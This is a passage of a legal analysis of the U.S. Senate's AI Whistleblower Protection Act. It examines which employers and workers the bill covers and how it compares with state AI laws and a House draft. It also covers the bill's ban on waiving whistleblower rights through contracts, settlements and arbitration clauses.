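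Two Senate bills would partly address a client's role in retaliation. Section 4712 currently bars a contractor from punishing a whistleblower even at a federal official's request, except under certain mandatory orders within the official's authority. S. 874, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025, would remove the exception by declaring that no executive branch official has authority to request a reprisal. It would also let agencies propose discipline for an official who requests one.

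The Senate passed S. 874 without objection on 29 April (Congressional Record, 2026). Its sponsor, Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, said that loopholes had sometimes let federal officials retaliate against whistleblowers "with absolutely no accountability". The Lobby News' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025) listed the bill after that vote as held at the desk, with House passage pending. On 21 May the Senate passed S. 4631, a 2026 version with almost the same wording. S. 4631 replaces a different paragraph number of the parallel defence statute than S. 874 does, apparently to correct a cross-reference (Congressional Record, 2026).

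Both bills would also replace "employee" with "protected individual" and define that term to include contractors and grant recipients themselves, even state governments. This definition is a closer precedent for the evaluating organisation than *Lawson*. It shows that Congress can extend "individual" to organisations but must do so expressly. The two bills are narrower than the AI bill in one respect, because they would protect a former employee only if she reported before she left.

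Gitau and colleagues' written-agreement test would cover many people besides evaluators. Corporate customers with early access to a model, outside lawyers, insurers and investors who receive safety information under a confidentiality agreement could all qualify. Some of them might have valuable information, but a developer that wanted to end an ordinary commercial relationship would have to worry about whether the other side had ever complained to a regulator.

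The larger difficulty is that the rest of section 3 is written for employment relationships. An evaluator who loses access to a model has not necessarily suffered in the "terms and conditions" of her employment, because her own organisation still pays her and may give her another project. Double back pay would not help someone the developer did not pay. A court could order the developer to restore access as an "appropriate remedy", but Congress would do better to add withdrawal of access to the list of forbidden acts.

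Developers could respond by giving outsiders less access. A company that cannot easily drop an evaluator who reports to Congress has a reason not to invite one in, at least while outside testing is voluntary. The objection would be stronger if the bill made access hard to end for any reason, but a developer could still end a partnership because the work was poor or the project had finished, provided it could prove it would have done so without the report.

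### Does "directly or indirectly" already reach the developer?

A defender of the bill could say that most of these changes are unnecessary because Section 3(a) forbids an employer to retaliate "directly or indirectly". If a data labeller reports a danger to Congress and the developer tells her vendor to fire her, the developer has surely caused her dismissal indirectly.

She would still have a good claim against the vendor. The vendor might argue that it dismissed her to please a client, not because of her report. But the client complained because of the report, so the report contributed to the dismissal, and the vendor would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed her without it. If she earned $40,000 a year and was out of work for a year, the vendor would owe her $80,000 in double back pay, before interest. The developer, which made the decision, would owe nothing unless the ban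 also applied to it.

"Indirectly" describes how an employer might retaliate, but it does not make a company an employer, so the labeller would first have to show that the developer is an employer for the purposes of her claim. Like a former employee whose old company no longer pays her, she could argue that the developer is an employer because it has paid staff, and that section 3(a) protects any covered individual, not only the employer's own. In section 3(a)(3), where the drafters meant a worker's own employer, they wrote "the employer of the covered individual".

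Some courts have read other employment laws in this way. In *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson* (1973), a male private nurse complained that a hospital had kept him from working for female patients. The patients, not the hospital, would have been his employers. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed him to sue the hospital under Title VII, partly because the relevant section protects "any individual," not only a company's own employees. Other courts have been less willing to let workers sue a company that interfered with their job but did not employ them.

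The AI bill's definition of an employer supports a narrower reading, because it refers to payment "in exchange for the covered individual providing work to the person". That wording would have very little effect if every company with a payroll were an employer in relation to everyone else's workers. The Supreme Court also observed in *Lawson* that discharge, demotion and the other acts on a similar list are commonly actions an employer takes against its own employees. On the narrower reading, "indirectly" would still cover a developer that asked a friendly recruiter to spread rumours about one of the developer's own engineers.

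A developer's lawyers could also draw an argument from S. 874, the contractor bill that Senator Grassley joined Peters in introducing in March 2025, two months before he introduced the AI bill. S. 874 expressly covers a client that asks a contractor to retaliate, and the AI bill does not. The lawyers could argue that Grassley knew how to address the problem and left it out of the AI bill. The argument is not conclusive, because section 4712 lacks the AI bill's phrase "directly or indirectly" and so needed a specific rule.

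The Labor Department would usually decide first, and its record under a similar law, Sarbanes-Oxley, is discouraging. Gitau and colleagues recount that the department's narrow readings led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the public company. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the provision, protested, and Congress amended it in 2010. An agency worker with a claim against a developer would face the same kind of threshold objection, and *Darden* would encourage a cautious reading because the Court there refused to stretch a word beyond its ordinary legal meaning to serve a statute's purpose.

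The labeller's argument is therefore plausible, but a lawyer could not advise her to rely on it. Congress could remove most of the doubt by using the same phrase in the definition of an employer, to cover anyone who "directly or indirectly" pays for a person's work. A developer would then also be the employer of a labeller whose time it pays a vendor for, and of a freelancer whose one-person company it pays. The labeller's warnings to the developer's safety staff would also become protected internal reports, since those staff would work for one of her employers. The change would not help the evaluator at a non-profit whose access is free, because the developer pays nobody for her work. Protecting her would require something like the written-agreement rule and a ban on ending access because of a report.

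## Which employers are covered

Section 2(8) of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a U.S. Senate bill, defines an employer as "any person" engaged in commerce, or in an activity affecting commerce, who pays a covered individual for work. The definition doesn't mention AI and sets no minimum for staff, revenue or computing power. It therefore covers a hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool as well as the company that trained it.

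Descriptions of the bill are often narrower than its text. Legal 500 refers to workers at "AI companies", and Sen. Grassley's office quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, on "employees in the industry". Neither phrase appears in the bill, and a court would give them little weight against the bill's plain wording.

### Size and commerce

The words "engaged in commerce" exclude almost no employer, because section 2(5) extends them to any business in which a labour dispute would hinder commerce. The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 defines commerce in virtually the same words but covers only employers with at least 50 employees, and Title VII covers only those with at least 15. The AI bill has no such threshold, so it would bind a start-up whose only paid worker is a freelance programmer. It would probably also bind a start-up that paid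 the programmer only in shares, since the definition refers to "any compensation".

### Employers that only use AI

The bill limits coverage more by what a worker reports than by who employs her. Its definition of an AI violation covers the "use" of AI as well as its development and deployment, so an ordinary business that uses AI can commit one. A loan officer might tell the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that her bank's credit model marks down applicants because of their sex, which federal lending law forbids. A nurse might tell her manager that the hospital has ignored repeated warnings about software that misses sepsis in children. The loan officer has the easier case, because the hospital could argue that a risk to its own patients is not a danger to "public health".

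The definition also covers any federal violation "related to or committed during" the use of AI. Suppose a restaurant chain fails to pay overtime while using AI software to plan shifts. The software has nothing to do with the unpaid wages, but the violation occurred during the use of AI. Read literally, the bill would become a general whistleblower law for every company that uses AI. A court would probably require some connection between the violation and the AI, but the word "or" makes that hard to justify.

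The exclusion of common commercial products narrows this broad coverage, whoever the employer is. If a delivery driver complains that a navigation app keeps sending vans down a dangerous road, his employer could argue that the app is not AI under the bill. The driver would rely on the one description of AI that the exclusion does not apply to, which covers machine learning and similar techniques. A court might apply that description only to the techniques themselves, and not to finished products that contain them, so that the exclusion still has some effect.

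Even then, many workplace tools would fall outside the exclusion. A bank's own credit model, for example, is not a common commercial product. A records system that thousands of hospitals buy might be one, even if it has a feature that suggests diagnoses, because the bill does not define "common".

The exclusion applies fully to security reports, which must concern an "artificial system" comparable to the state of the art. Most businesses that only use AI have no such system that could be stolen. A cloud company that stores a leading model for its developer has one, so its engineers could report weak security there even though the company neither built nor uses the model.

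### Can an individual manager be liable?

An executive who fires an engineer would not normally count as her employer, even though the definition lists "any officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, agent" among the persons who can be employers. To qualify, the person must also pay her in exchange for work she provides "to the person", and normally the company pays her and receives her work.

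The list probably comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which names the same five categories in the same order. Sarbanes-Oxley puts them in the ban itself, so neither a company nor any of its officers or employees may retaliate, and managers can be personally liable. The AI bill moves the list into the definition of an employer and adds the payment condition, which removes most of the list's effect.

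An engineer's lawyer would object that this makes the words "officer" and "employee" nearly pointless. The procedural rules support this objection a little, since the Labor Department must notify "each person named in the complaint, including the employer", which implies that a complaint can name someone else. But the rule for going to court mentions only an action "against the employer".

Title VII offers a partial comparison because it defines an employer to include "any agent" of the company, but most federal appeals courts have refused to hold managers personally liable under it. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have exempted firms with fewer than 15 employees while allowing suits against individuals. That reasoning does not apply to the AI bill, which has no exemption for small employers. By contrast, the family leave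 act expressly includes anyone who acts "in the interest of an employer" toward its employees. Many courts have held managers liable under that phrase, but the AI bill has no equivalent.

A court would therefore probably dismiss a claim against an ordinary manager, but would allow one against a founder who runs an unincorporated business and pays staff from his own account. Most workers would lose little money as a result, because the company is the better source of compensation. The lack of personal liability would matter more if the company had collapsed, or if the threat of liability might have deterred a manager from retaliating.

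Gitau and colleagues want Congress to deter individuals directly. They propose civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also create a criminal offence, punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the victim had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. The bill is mainly about such dangers, so the higher maximum would apply in many cases.

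As drafted, the $10,000 civil penalty would miss most managers unless Congress also changed the definition of an employer, because it would apply to a person who "violates subsection (a)" and only an employer can do that. The criminal proposal avoids this problem by naming officers, managers and others who authorise the retaliation or knowingly take part. Federal law already makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues point out that that law does not cover retaliation for a report to Congress.

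### Universities and government bodies

A private university that pays its researchers would be an employer. A doctoral student paid to run experiments in an AI laboratory would have a good claim to protection, but a student on a fellowship with no duties would struggle to show that the university paid her for work.

A state university is different because courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court applied this presumption to the False Claims Act and held that private parties could not sue a state under it. The AI bill's phrase "or other individual or entity" is broad but does not mention governments, whereas the family leave act's definition of an employer expressly includes public agencies.

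Clearer wording would not be enough to cover the states, because the Constitution generally prevents Congress from using its commerce power to let private people sue a state without its consent. In *Federal Maritime Commission v. South Carolina State Ports Authority* (2002), the Supreme Court applied the same limit to complaints that private parties bring before a federal agency. Later that year the First Circuit relied on the decision to block whistleblower complaints against Rhode Island at the Labor Department. State immunity would also defeat a complaint by a researcher at a state university, unless the state consented or the department took up the case itself.

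Cities and counties do not have this immunity. In *Cook County v. Chandler* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a county is a "person" under the False Claims Act. A city police analyst who reported the department's facial recognition system would therefore be in a stronger position than a state police analyst who did the same.

The presumption also protects federal agencies. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which uses the same danger standard, already covers most of their civil servants, so the omission matters less for them. Most staff at the Energy Department's national laboratories are not civil servants, because contractors run nearly all of the laboratories. The AI bill would cover a researcher at Los Alamos, which a private company runs, but probably not one at Lawrence Berkeley, which the University of California runs. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), the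 Supreme Court held that the university kept its state immunity even when it ran a federal laboratory and the federal government had agreed to pay any judgment.

### Foreign laboratories and work abroad

A foreign company can be a "person" engaged in commerce. If a Chinese or French laboratory opens a research office in California and pays staff there, it would be their employer under the bill. The staff would not need to be American citizens.

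Work done abroad is much harder to bring within the bill, because courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), an American dismissed from his job in Saudi Arabia sued his employer for discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected his argument that Title VII's broad definition of commerce showed that Congress meant it to apply abroad. Congress responded by amending Title VII to protect American citizens who work abroad for American-controlled companies. The AI bill has a similarly broad definition of commerce but no such provision for Americans working abroad.

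Courts have taken the same approach in whistleblower cases. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), the First Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect an Argentine who worked for the American company's subsidiaries in Latin America. The facts of the Ninth Circuit's *Daramola v. Oracle* (2024) are closer to how the AI industry works. Tayo Daramola worked remotely from Canada for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary, on projects for American customers, and lost for the same reason.

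A London researcher employed by an American developer's British subsidiary would therefore probably have no claim if the subsidiary dismissed her for writing to a U.S. senator, but a colleague in San Francisco who sent the same letter about the same model would be protected. The bill does not require the danger to arise in the United States, so the San Francisco colleague could also report what she knew about the London office.

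### Parent companies and payroll firms

Technology groups often employ staff through one company and keep management, intellectual property or shares in others. An outside payroll firm causes little difficulty if it merely passes on the developer's money, because the developer still pays the worker and receives her work.

A parent company may not count as the employer of its subsidiary's workers. Suppose a subsidiary pays a researcher and uses her work, but an executive of the parent orders her dismissal. She has a claim against the subsidiary. To bring a claim against the parent as well, she would have to show that the two companies operate as one employer, which courts judge by factors such as shared management and central control of personnel decisions. Owning a subsidiary does not by itself make the parent responsible for what the subsidiary does.

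The group's structure may also affect whom she can safely warn. If the group's head of safety is on the parent's payroll, a warning to him might not count as an internal report, just as an agency worker's warning to the client might not. Some researchers would not know which company pays him.

The AI bill lacks a rule that treats companies under common control as one employer. Such a rule would let the researcher bring a claim against the parent and warn its safety staff. Copying the 2010 amendment to Sarbanes-Oxley, which brought in workers at subsidiaries, would not do this, because the AI bill already protects a subsidiary's workers against the subsidiary.

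### The state laws and the House draft

California's SB 53 uses a much narrower definition. Its whistleblower rules, in force since January 2026, apply only to a "frontier developer", a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rules protect only a "covered employee", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer without that responsibility, or a freelance tester, is not protected. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including providing an anonymous internal reporting channel.

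New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on the largest frontier developers but leaves whistleblowing to section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers nearly every private employer. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, and its general Whistleblower Act covers employers of any size. Illinois amended that act, effective 2025, to include substantial and specific dangers, so New York is not the only exception, contrary to what Sayidali and colleagues suggest.

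Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), on 4 June. Its whistleblower provision, section 113, restricts "AI companies", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that represents employers, concludes that the section covers workers at any employer. The firm's reading is more likely to be right, because official descriptions of the Senate bill also refer to "AI companies" although its text covers far more employers.

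| Law or proposal | Employers | Workers protected | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Anyone in commerce who pays a covered individual for work | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Federal violations connected with AI, failures to respond to dangers, security lapses |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 53's safety rules |
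| New York: RAISE Act and Labor Law section 740 | RAISE Act: frontier developers. Section 740: private employers of any size | Section 740: current and former employees, individual contractors | Section 740: legal violations, substantial and specific dangers |
| Illinois: SB 315 and Whistleblower Act | SB 315: frontier developers. Whistleblower Act: employers of any size | Whistleblower Act: employees | Whistleblower Act: legal violations, substantial and specific dangers |
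| Great American AI Act draft, section 113 | Any employer, according to Fisher Phillips | Employees and independent contractors | Federal violations connected with AI |

Section 113 appears weaker than the Senate bill in other ways. Fisher Phillips describes protection for reporting legal violations to regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement and Congress, but does not mention protection for reporting dangers that break no law or for warning a supervisor.

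The draft's revenue threshold would affect whistleblowers indirectly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have to publish a safety framework and, according to the summary, comply with it. An engineer at such a company could report a breach of the framework as a violation of federal law. The same lapse at a smaller developer might not be a violation, because the developer would not be required to have a framework.

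For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and it counted whistleblower protection among the standards better set federally. A Californian risk researcher could then lose her right under SB 53 to report a catastrophic danger that involved no violation of federal law, and section 113 would not replace that right. General employment statutes would survive because, as *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) explains, the draft leaves laws of general applicability alone. Workers in New York and Illinois would therefore keep protection that employees covered by SB 53 might lose.

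Obernolte and Trahan have since split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, lists its duties as publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and submitting to outside review. Whistleblower protection is not on the list. The sponsors divided the draft by committee, and the House companion to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is before the Education and Workforce Committee, so they may have left section 113 out. In September Obernolte said the House could recombine the pieces into one bill for a vote in December, which might restore section 113.

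### How wide should the definition be?

A threshold based on computing power or revenue would make workers' rights depend on facts that many of them do not know. An engineer may not know how much computing power was used to train a model, and her company would have an incentive to dispute her estimate after firing her. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product on sale.

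Dangers can also arise when an organisation uses a model, and its own staff may be the only people who see them. For example, the developer of a diagnostic tool may never learn that a hospital has switched off its warnings. An employer of any size that does not retaliate would owe nothing under the bill.

Employers have a different concern, because they have to defend honest dismissals as well as dishonest ones. In June 2025 Fisher Phillips warned clients to expect complaints about "subjective concerns" such as supposedly biased algorithms or inadequate safeguards. It advised them to preserve internal messages about AI and suggested that industry groups comment on the bill's scope, since it could cover every employer that uses AI tools. For example, a dentist with six staff might dismiss a receptionist for lateness a month after she complained about his X-ray software. If her complaint qualifies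 and contributed to the decision, he would need clear and convincing evidence that he would have dismissed her anyway. Unlike a large developer, he probably has no personnel department to keep the records he would need.

The airline procedure gives him some protection. The Labor Department must dismiss a complaint without a full investigation if the worker cannot make an initial case, and it can order someone who files a frivolous complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. Neither rule would help him much if the receptionist had a plausible case or if the dispute reached a federal court.

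Employers' strongest objection is to the words "committed during", which would extend a law about AI to disputes about overtime. Congress could delete them and lose little, because "related to" would still cover a biased credit model. A 15-employee minimum would exempt a small dental practice, but it would also exempt small testing firms and young laboratories, whose staff may see serious dangers first. To protect small businesses, Congress could apply the minimum only to employers that neither develop nor test AI.

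## The ban on waiving rights by contract

Section 3(c) of the U.S. Senate bill, the non-waiver clause, would prevent employers from having workers sign away their protection when they are hired or when they leave. No "contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" could leave a worker's rights and remedies under section 3 "waived or altered", and neither could the conditions of an independent contractor's work. The ban also explicitly covers agreements that require arbitration or mediation first.

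To waive a right is to give it up, as when an engineer promises never to bring a claim under the bill. To alter a right is to change it without removing it, for example by letting her bring the claim but halving what she can recover. A condition of employment is a term she must accept to get or keep the job, whether or not she signs anything. For a freelance tester, the equivalent might be the terms she has to click through on a developer's website before the developer will pay her.

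"Policy form" is probably missing a comma, since the whistleblower laws for railway and food-safety workers list "policy" and "form" as separate items. With the comma, the clause covers both staff handbooks and standard forms. Even if a court read "policy form" as a single kind of document, a handbook rule that staff must obey would still be a condition of employment.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley model

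The drafters appear to have copied the phrase from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had no non-waiver clause when Congress passed it in 2002. In *Guyden v. Aetna* (2008), a federal appeals court sent a whistleblower's claim under that act to arbitration. Congress added a clause through the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, now section 1514A(e) of title 18, under which the rights and remedies "may not be waived by any agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". A separate paragraph invalidates pre-dispute arbitration agreements.

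The AI bill adds "contract", "altered" and the reference to independent contractors. Adding "contract" changes little, since every contract is an agreement. The reference to independent contractors is necessary because the bill protects freelancers, whose terms are not conditions of employment. "Altered" matters most, because an employer can weaken a right considerably while insisting that the worker still has it.

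The idea behind "altered" appears in an older federal law. *Waiver of rights* (1983), a section of the U.S. Code, voids any agreement by migrant and seasonal farmworkers "purporting to waive or to modify their rights" under the law that protects them. "Altered" and "modify" mean much the same, so a court could look to that law for guidance on what "altered" covers.

All of these clauses protect only the rights in their own statutes. An agreement that conflicts with section 3 of the AI bill would be void only to the extent of the conflict. A severance agreement might require an engineer to return her laptop, keep product plans from competitors and give up claims for unpaid bonuses, and the bill would not affect those terms. It also would not affect a promise not to give interviews, because section 3 gives her no right to speak to journalists. Fisher Phillips tells employers that no contract,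 including a nondisclosure agreement, could "interfere with" workers' rights under the bill. That is right if it refers to protected disclosures, but most of what a nondisclosure agreement forbids would remain forbidden.

### Five terms an employer might try

Suppose a staff handbook forbids employees to contact regulators without the legal department's permission, and the company fires an engineer who wrote to the Justice Department without it. The company could argue that it fired her for breaking the rule, not for reporting, or that a report made against company policy is not a "lawful act". Both arguments should fail under section 3(c), because either would let a policy remove her protection.

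The clause would not punish the company for having the rule. An employee who read the handbook and kept quiet would have no claim, because nobody had retaliated against her. Gitau and colleagues regard this as the clause's main weakness, because the clause helps only people who already know their rights and are willing to take the risk. They propose a further ban on impeding or discouraging reports, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17.

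A term that shortens the time to sue is a better test of the word "altered". Suppose a worker's contract replaces the bill's multi-year time limits for lawsuits with six months from the events. If the company fires her on 1 March, the contractual deadline is 1 September. She must first give the Labor Department 180 days to decide her complaint, so even if she files it on the day she is fired, she can't sue until 28 August, four days before the deadline. If she files a week later, the deadline passes before she can sue.

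Courts have disagreed about contract terms that shorten the deadline to sue where a statute does not mention them. In 1992 the Seventh Circuit enforced a six-month limit against claims of race discrimination. In *Boaz v. FedEx* (2013), the Sixth Circuit refused to enforce one against claims under the federal minimum-wage and equal-pay laws, because it operated as a waiver of rights that workers cannot waive. Under the AI bill, a worker would not need to show that a shorter deadline amounts to a waiver, because it plainly alters her right to sue.

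Jury waivers are common in employment contracts, and federal courts usually enforce them if the worker agreed knowingly and voluntarily. Section 3(b) entitles "a party" to a jury trial in court, so section 3(c) would make an advance waiver unenforceable. Read literally, section 3(c) would also forbid the two sides in a lawsuit from agreeing to let a judge decide the case, as they often do, because that agreement waives the same right. It is hard to believe that Congress would want this.

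A cap on damages would fail for the same reason as a shorter deadline. If a researcher were owed $1.2 million in double back pay and her contract capped damages at one year's salary of $300,000, she would lose $900,000. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the company could at least argue that she had kept her remedy and waived only part of it. The AI bill also bars contracts from altering a remedy, which the cap would do.

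The last example is a promise to repay severance. A company pays a departing engineer $100,000, and she agrees to return it if she ever complains to the government. She then writes to a Senate committee, and the company demands the money. Section 3(a) protects her from punishment for writing, and a demand for $100,000 because she wrote is a punishment, which the contract cannot authorise in advance. This holds even if the company argues that she waived nothing because she was free to write and did.

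*EEOC v. Cosmair* (1987) supports this conclusion. Cosmair dismissed an employee, who then signed a release in return for severance pay. When he filed an age discrimination charge, the company stopped the payments. The Fifth Circuit upheld an order requiring Cosmair to resume them. It held that he could not waive his right to file a charge, and that stopping his pay for filing one was retaliation. The court also said that he could waive his right to recover money. This distinction between going to the government and collecting compensation is central to the dispute over settlements.

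### Would the clause void a paid settlement?

Suppose a company demotes an engineer in May because she warned a senator about a model. In June she resigns, accepts $150,000 and signs a general release that expressly covers the demotion. In July she files a complaint about the demotion with the Labor Department. On a literal reading, the release is void because it is an agreement that waives her remedies under section 3, and she can pursue the claim, although a court might deduct the $150,000 from anything she wins.

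The literal reading has some support beyond the word "any". Section 3(c) has no exception, though Congress and agencies have written exceptions into other waiver rules. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 lets a worker release age discrimination claims if she has had enough time and information to consider the release, but not claims that arise after she signs. A Labor Department rule reproduced by FindLaw covers workers on H-2B visas, which are for temporary jobs outside farming. It voids agreements to "waive or modify" their rights but makes an exception for settlements.

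The Supreme Court has also strictly limited waivers under the federal wage law. In *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), a bank paid a former night watchman the overtime it owed him in return for a release. He then sued for the additional damages the law provides, an amount equal to the unpaid overtime, and the Court held that the release did not bar his suit. The AI bill's double back pay resembles those damages.

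The sponsor's complaint about severance agreements gives the literal reading less support. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office objects that these agreements deter disclosures to the government. Releasing the claim about the demotion would not deter such disclosures, because the engineer could write to the senator again.

Employers would rely mainly on *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver* (1974), where the Supreme Court said that a worker cannot waive Title VII rights in advance (a prospective waiver) but can give up an existing claim in a voluntary settlement (a retrospective waiver). They would argue that section 3(c) likewise forbids only prospective waivers. The words around "agreement" slightly support this argument, since employers normally impose policies and conditions of employment before any dispute.

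Courts had a nearly identical dispute over family leave. A Labor Department regulation said that employees "cannot waive" their rights under the Family and Medical Leave Act, without distinguishing past claims from future ones. In *Faris v. Williams WPC-I* (2003), the Fifth Circuit interpreted it to bar only waivers of future claims. The Fourth Circuit held in *Taylor v. Progress Energy* (2007) that a worker could not release even a past claim without approval from the department or a court. The department disagreed and in 2008 rewrote the regulation to allow releases of past claims without approval.

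The AI bill's own text also strongly supports permitting settlements. It adopts the airline-worker procedure, which allows the Secretary of Labor, the worker and the employer to end a case by settlement. That part of the procedure would be useless if section 3(c) voided every settlement. The Labor Department already treats settlements as permitted under Sarbanes-Oxley. Its 2015 rules, issued five years after Congress added that act's non-waiver clause, still provide for them.

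However, the airline procedure supports only settlements that the Secretary agrees to. This suggests a middle reading, under which a release would be valid if the Labor Department approved it, but a private severance release like the engineer's would not. A settlement in court would be safe on almost any reading, because the judge would normally dismiss the case for good, and the engineer would then be bound by a judgment as well as a contract. Awkwardly, under the middle reading, a cautious employer would have to ask a departing worker to file a complaint so that the department could approve the deal.

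The literal reading would also hurt workers. Few companies would pay $150,000 for a release that did not prevent a claim, so a worker who wanted to settle quickly might get no offer. Courts would therefore probably let workers release existing retaliation claims if they do so knowingly and for payment. A release approved by the Labor Department would be considerably safer for the employer than one signed in a meeting with the personnel department.

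On every reading, the engineer's release could not cover later retaliation. If the company blacklisted her in September for the same warning to the senator, she would have a claim that did not exist when she signed in June. The relevant date is the date of the retaliation, even if the report and the danger are both older than the release.

### Gag terms in settlements

Even a valid settlement may contain an unlawful term. Joseph Macktal, an electrician at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, settled a retaliation complaint. One paragraph of the agreement restricted his ability to give the authorities evidence about the plant. The Labor Department decided that the paragraph was unlawful, removed it and approved the rest. In *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991), the Fifth Circuit held that the department could accept or reject the agreement but could not impose a version the parties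 had not agreed to.

The department's current practice is stricter at the outset. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which investigates whistleblower complaints, issued guidelines on settlements in 2016. The agency will not approve terms that stop a worker from giving information to the government, require her to tell her employer first, make her declare that she has not already given information, or make her give up a government reward for it.

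The same guidelines would probably apply to complaints under the AI bill. They would not help someone who had never filed a complaint, because the department does not review ordinary severance agreements. If the company tried to enforce the gag term, she would have to invoke section 3(c) herself. She would have a good case, because a promise not to report future dangers is a prospective waiver under any interpretation.

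### Agreements signed before the bill becomes law

Many of the people the bill is meant to protect have already signed their contracts. The bill has no effective-date provision, so it would take effect on the day the President signed it. It does not specify whether section 3(c) would apply to contracts already in force.

*Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) sets the test for whether a law applies to past events. Landgraf left her job in 1986 after a co-worker sexually harassed her. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which first allowed damages for such harassment under Title VII. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new damages to her case. Under its test, a court first asks whether Congress clearly stated which past events a law covers. If it did not, the court presumes that the law does not take away rights people had when they acted, increase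 their liability for past conduct or attach new duties to completed transactions. Changes that affect only procedure or a court's jurisdiction can usually apply to earlier events.

This test would rule out claims about retaliation that happened before enactment, whatever the worker had signed. The harder case is retaliation after enactment against a worker who signed her agreement before it.

Dodd-Frank left the same question open when it added the non-waiver clause to Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010, and federal district judges split over whether the clause applied to existing arbitration agreements. In *Pezza v. Investors Capital Corp.* (2011), a judge in Massachusetts applied the ban to an existing agreement because it changed only which tribunal would hear the case, not the parties' underlying rights. Judges in Nevada and Washington, D.C., disagreed in *Henderson v. Masco Framing* (2011) and *Taylor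 v. Fannie Mae* (2012). They thought that an agreement to arbitrate was a contractual right, and that Congress had not clearly said it meant to disturb existing agreements.

*Pezza* would give workers limited help under the AI bill. Its reasoning fits arbitration clauses and perhaps jury waivers, but not caps on damages, which concern how much a company owes rather than who decides the case. If *Henderson* and *Taylor* are right, a company could try to keep all of these terms in its old contracts.

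Workers would have a better argument than the Sarbanes-Oxley plaintiffs did. Those plaintiffs sued under a right that had existed since 2002, so their employers could say they had made their contracts with it in mind. The right in the AI bill would be new, so a company that signed a contract in 2024 did not bargain over it, and the company could avoid liability by not retaliating after enactment. In *Fernandez-Vargas v. Gonzales* (2006), the Supreme Court applied a 1996 immigration law to a man who had re-entered the country illegally years earlier, partly because he had chosen to stay after the law changed. A worker could similarly argue that the bill regulates the company's later retaliation.

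Congress could settle in one sentence whether the ban applies to agreements signed before enactment. Its 2022 law restricting forced arbitration of sexual harassment claims applies to any dispute or claim that arises on or after the date of enactment, including new claims under older agreements.

Without such a sentence, current employees would be in a stronger position than people who have left. A handbook rule or condition of employment that a company keeps in force after enactment is a present term of the job, so applying the bill to it is hardly retroactive. Someone who took severance pay in 2025 completed her bargain before the law changed, and her old employer could argue that it had paid for every term in it. She could still use *Gardner-Denver* against any term that gave up future claims entirely, but she might need section 3(c) itself to challenge terms that only limited those claims,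 such as a damages cap or a six-month deadline.

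## Arbitration and mediation clauses

Section 3(c) of the U.S. Senate bill covers agreements that require a worker to go through "arbitration, mediation, or any other alternative dispute resolution process prior to seeking relief". It is unclear whether those words would keep every retaliation claim out of private arbitration. That depends largely on the phrase "prior to" and on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which courts apply to arbitration agreements unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

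### How an arbitration clause works

Workers often accept an arbitration clause without negotiating over it. Citigroup put its arbitration policy in an appendix to the staff handbook, and Erin Daly, an employee, accepted it electronically three times. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, explained in *Daly v. Citigroup Inc* (2019) that the policy made arbitration the only forum for employment disputes, including whistleblowing disputes, unless a statute kept them out of arbitration.

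If a worker who has accepted such a clause sues, the employer can ask the judge to compel arbitration. The judge considers whether the two sides agreed to arbitrate, whether their agreement covers the claim, and whether Congress meant to keep that kind of claim in court, but not whether the employer retaliated. If the judge grants the request, a private arbitrator decides that question.

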